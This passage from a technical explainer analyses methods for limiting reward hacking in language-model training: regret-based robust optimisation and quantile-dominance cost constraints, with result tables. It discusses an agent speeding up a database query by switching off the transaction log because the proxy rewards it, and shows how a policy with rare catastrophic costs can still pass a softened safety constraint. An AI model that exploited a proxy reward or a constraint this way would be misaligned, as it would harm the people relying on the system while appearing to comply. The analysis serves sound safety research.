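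In the earlier database example, an agent can speed up a query in several ways. Switching off the transaction log has the highest proxy reward, 10, and caching the results is next, with 7. With δ = 4, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret switches off the log 87.5% of the time and caches the results 12.5% of the time. A policy chosen for its worst-case value does each half the time. If the proxy ranks the options correctly, the first policy is better. Wang and colleagues prove that, under a correct ranking, the regret method never has lower true reward than the value method.

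But neither calculation uses the fact that human engineers switch off the log only 1% of the time. If switching it off has a hidden cost of 100, the true reward lies far outside a budget of 4, and the guarantee doesn't apply. Even with a budget of 100, the agent would still switch off the log about 25% of the time, because as the budget grows, the best policy approaches an equal choice among all the options rather than the trusted reference.

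To train a language model, Wang and colleagues add a small bonus to the reward of sampled answers and let the budget grow with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. They tested this on a policy with half a billion parameters, using one reward model as the proxy and a stronger one to score the results. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's largest improvement in score over the initial policy at any point in training.

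| Method | Best score from the stronger model | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-based | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, a standard method | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO, a standard method | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Penalising unfamiliar answers | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33.3 |

The result supports the claim that worst-case value is too pessimistic here, and it shows that average quality can keep improving far outside a ball of 2.30 nats. At 32.5 nats, however, the KL limit alone would allow a policy to always do something the initial model does once in 100 trillion attempts. The result doesn't show that using regret works better than using a ball, because neither standard method had a KL penalty and the comparison included no cap.

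Unlike a ball, the method also requires a rough estimate of how wrong the proxy can be. Wang and colleagues got theirs by comparing the proxy with the stronger reward model, which they also used to tune the other settings. If both reward models fail to penalize the same harm, the estimated budget will be too small to cover it.

### Constraining the whole distribution of a measured cost

Another alternative is to measure harm directly and control more than its average. Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then limits the average harm score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that the average can be low even when there are rare, severe failures. They want the policy's harm score to be stochastically smaller than the reference's, which means that the policy exceeds any given score no more often than the reference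 does.

An equivalent condition compares quantiles, so that the policy's median cost, its 99th-percentile cost and every other quantile must be no higher than the reference's. Training uses a softer version. If C_P(u) and C_Q(u) are the costs at quantile u, the constraint is

∫₀¹ w(u) · max(C_Q(u) − C_P(u), 0) du ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement and the weights w decide which quantiles matter most. Equal weights correspond to the average cost, and putting all the weight on the highest quantiles corresponds to conditional value at risk (CVaR).

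This softer constraint counts the quantiles where the policy improves on the reference and ignores those where it gets worse. Suppose the reference always has a cost of 20, while the policy has a cost of 0 in 99.9% of outputs and a million in the rest. With equal weights, the left side is 19.98, well above the κ of 10 used in the experiments. The policy therefore meets the constraint, even though its average cost is 1,000. Chittepu and colleagues say that their guarantee of lower risk holds only if the ignored part vanishes, and that this part typically approaches zero as training converges.

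The method was tested on a 3-billion-parameter language model. The table shows the percentage of responses that the learned harm model classified as safe.

| Training | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only (the reference) | 55% |
| Safe RLHF, limiting average cost | 93% |
| Dominance, equal weights | 92% |
| Dominance, weight near a single quantile | 88% |
| Dominance, CVaR weights | 97% |

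The choice of weights matters, and two of the dominance versions did slightly worse than Safe RLHF. The version with CVaR weights had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, and it lost some helpfulness. On HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an AI judge preferred the CVaR version's responses in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 25%, with ties in the rest. That lead is small given how much the results varied between training runs.

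The experiments provide little evidence about catastrophes, because the quantiles come from sampled responses, and a one-in-a-million failure would almost never appear among them. The method also depends on a harm model trained on human labels of harmful answers, so it can't control harms missing from those labels.

Without such a model, a designer would have to require that the policy's cost be stochastically no larger than the reference's under every possible cost function, and only exact imitation satisfies that. If the policy takes any action more often than the reference does, a cost function that assigns 1 to that action and 0 to all others violates the condition. A workable relaxation is to cap the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference's at 10, which ensures that under any cost function, the policy exceeds any given cost level at most ten times as often as the reference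 does.
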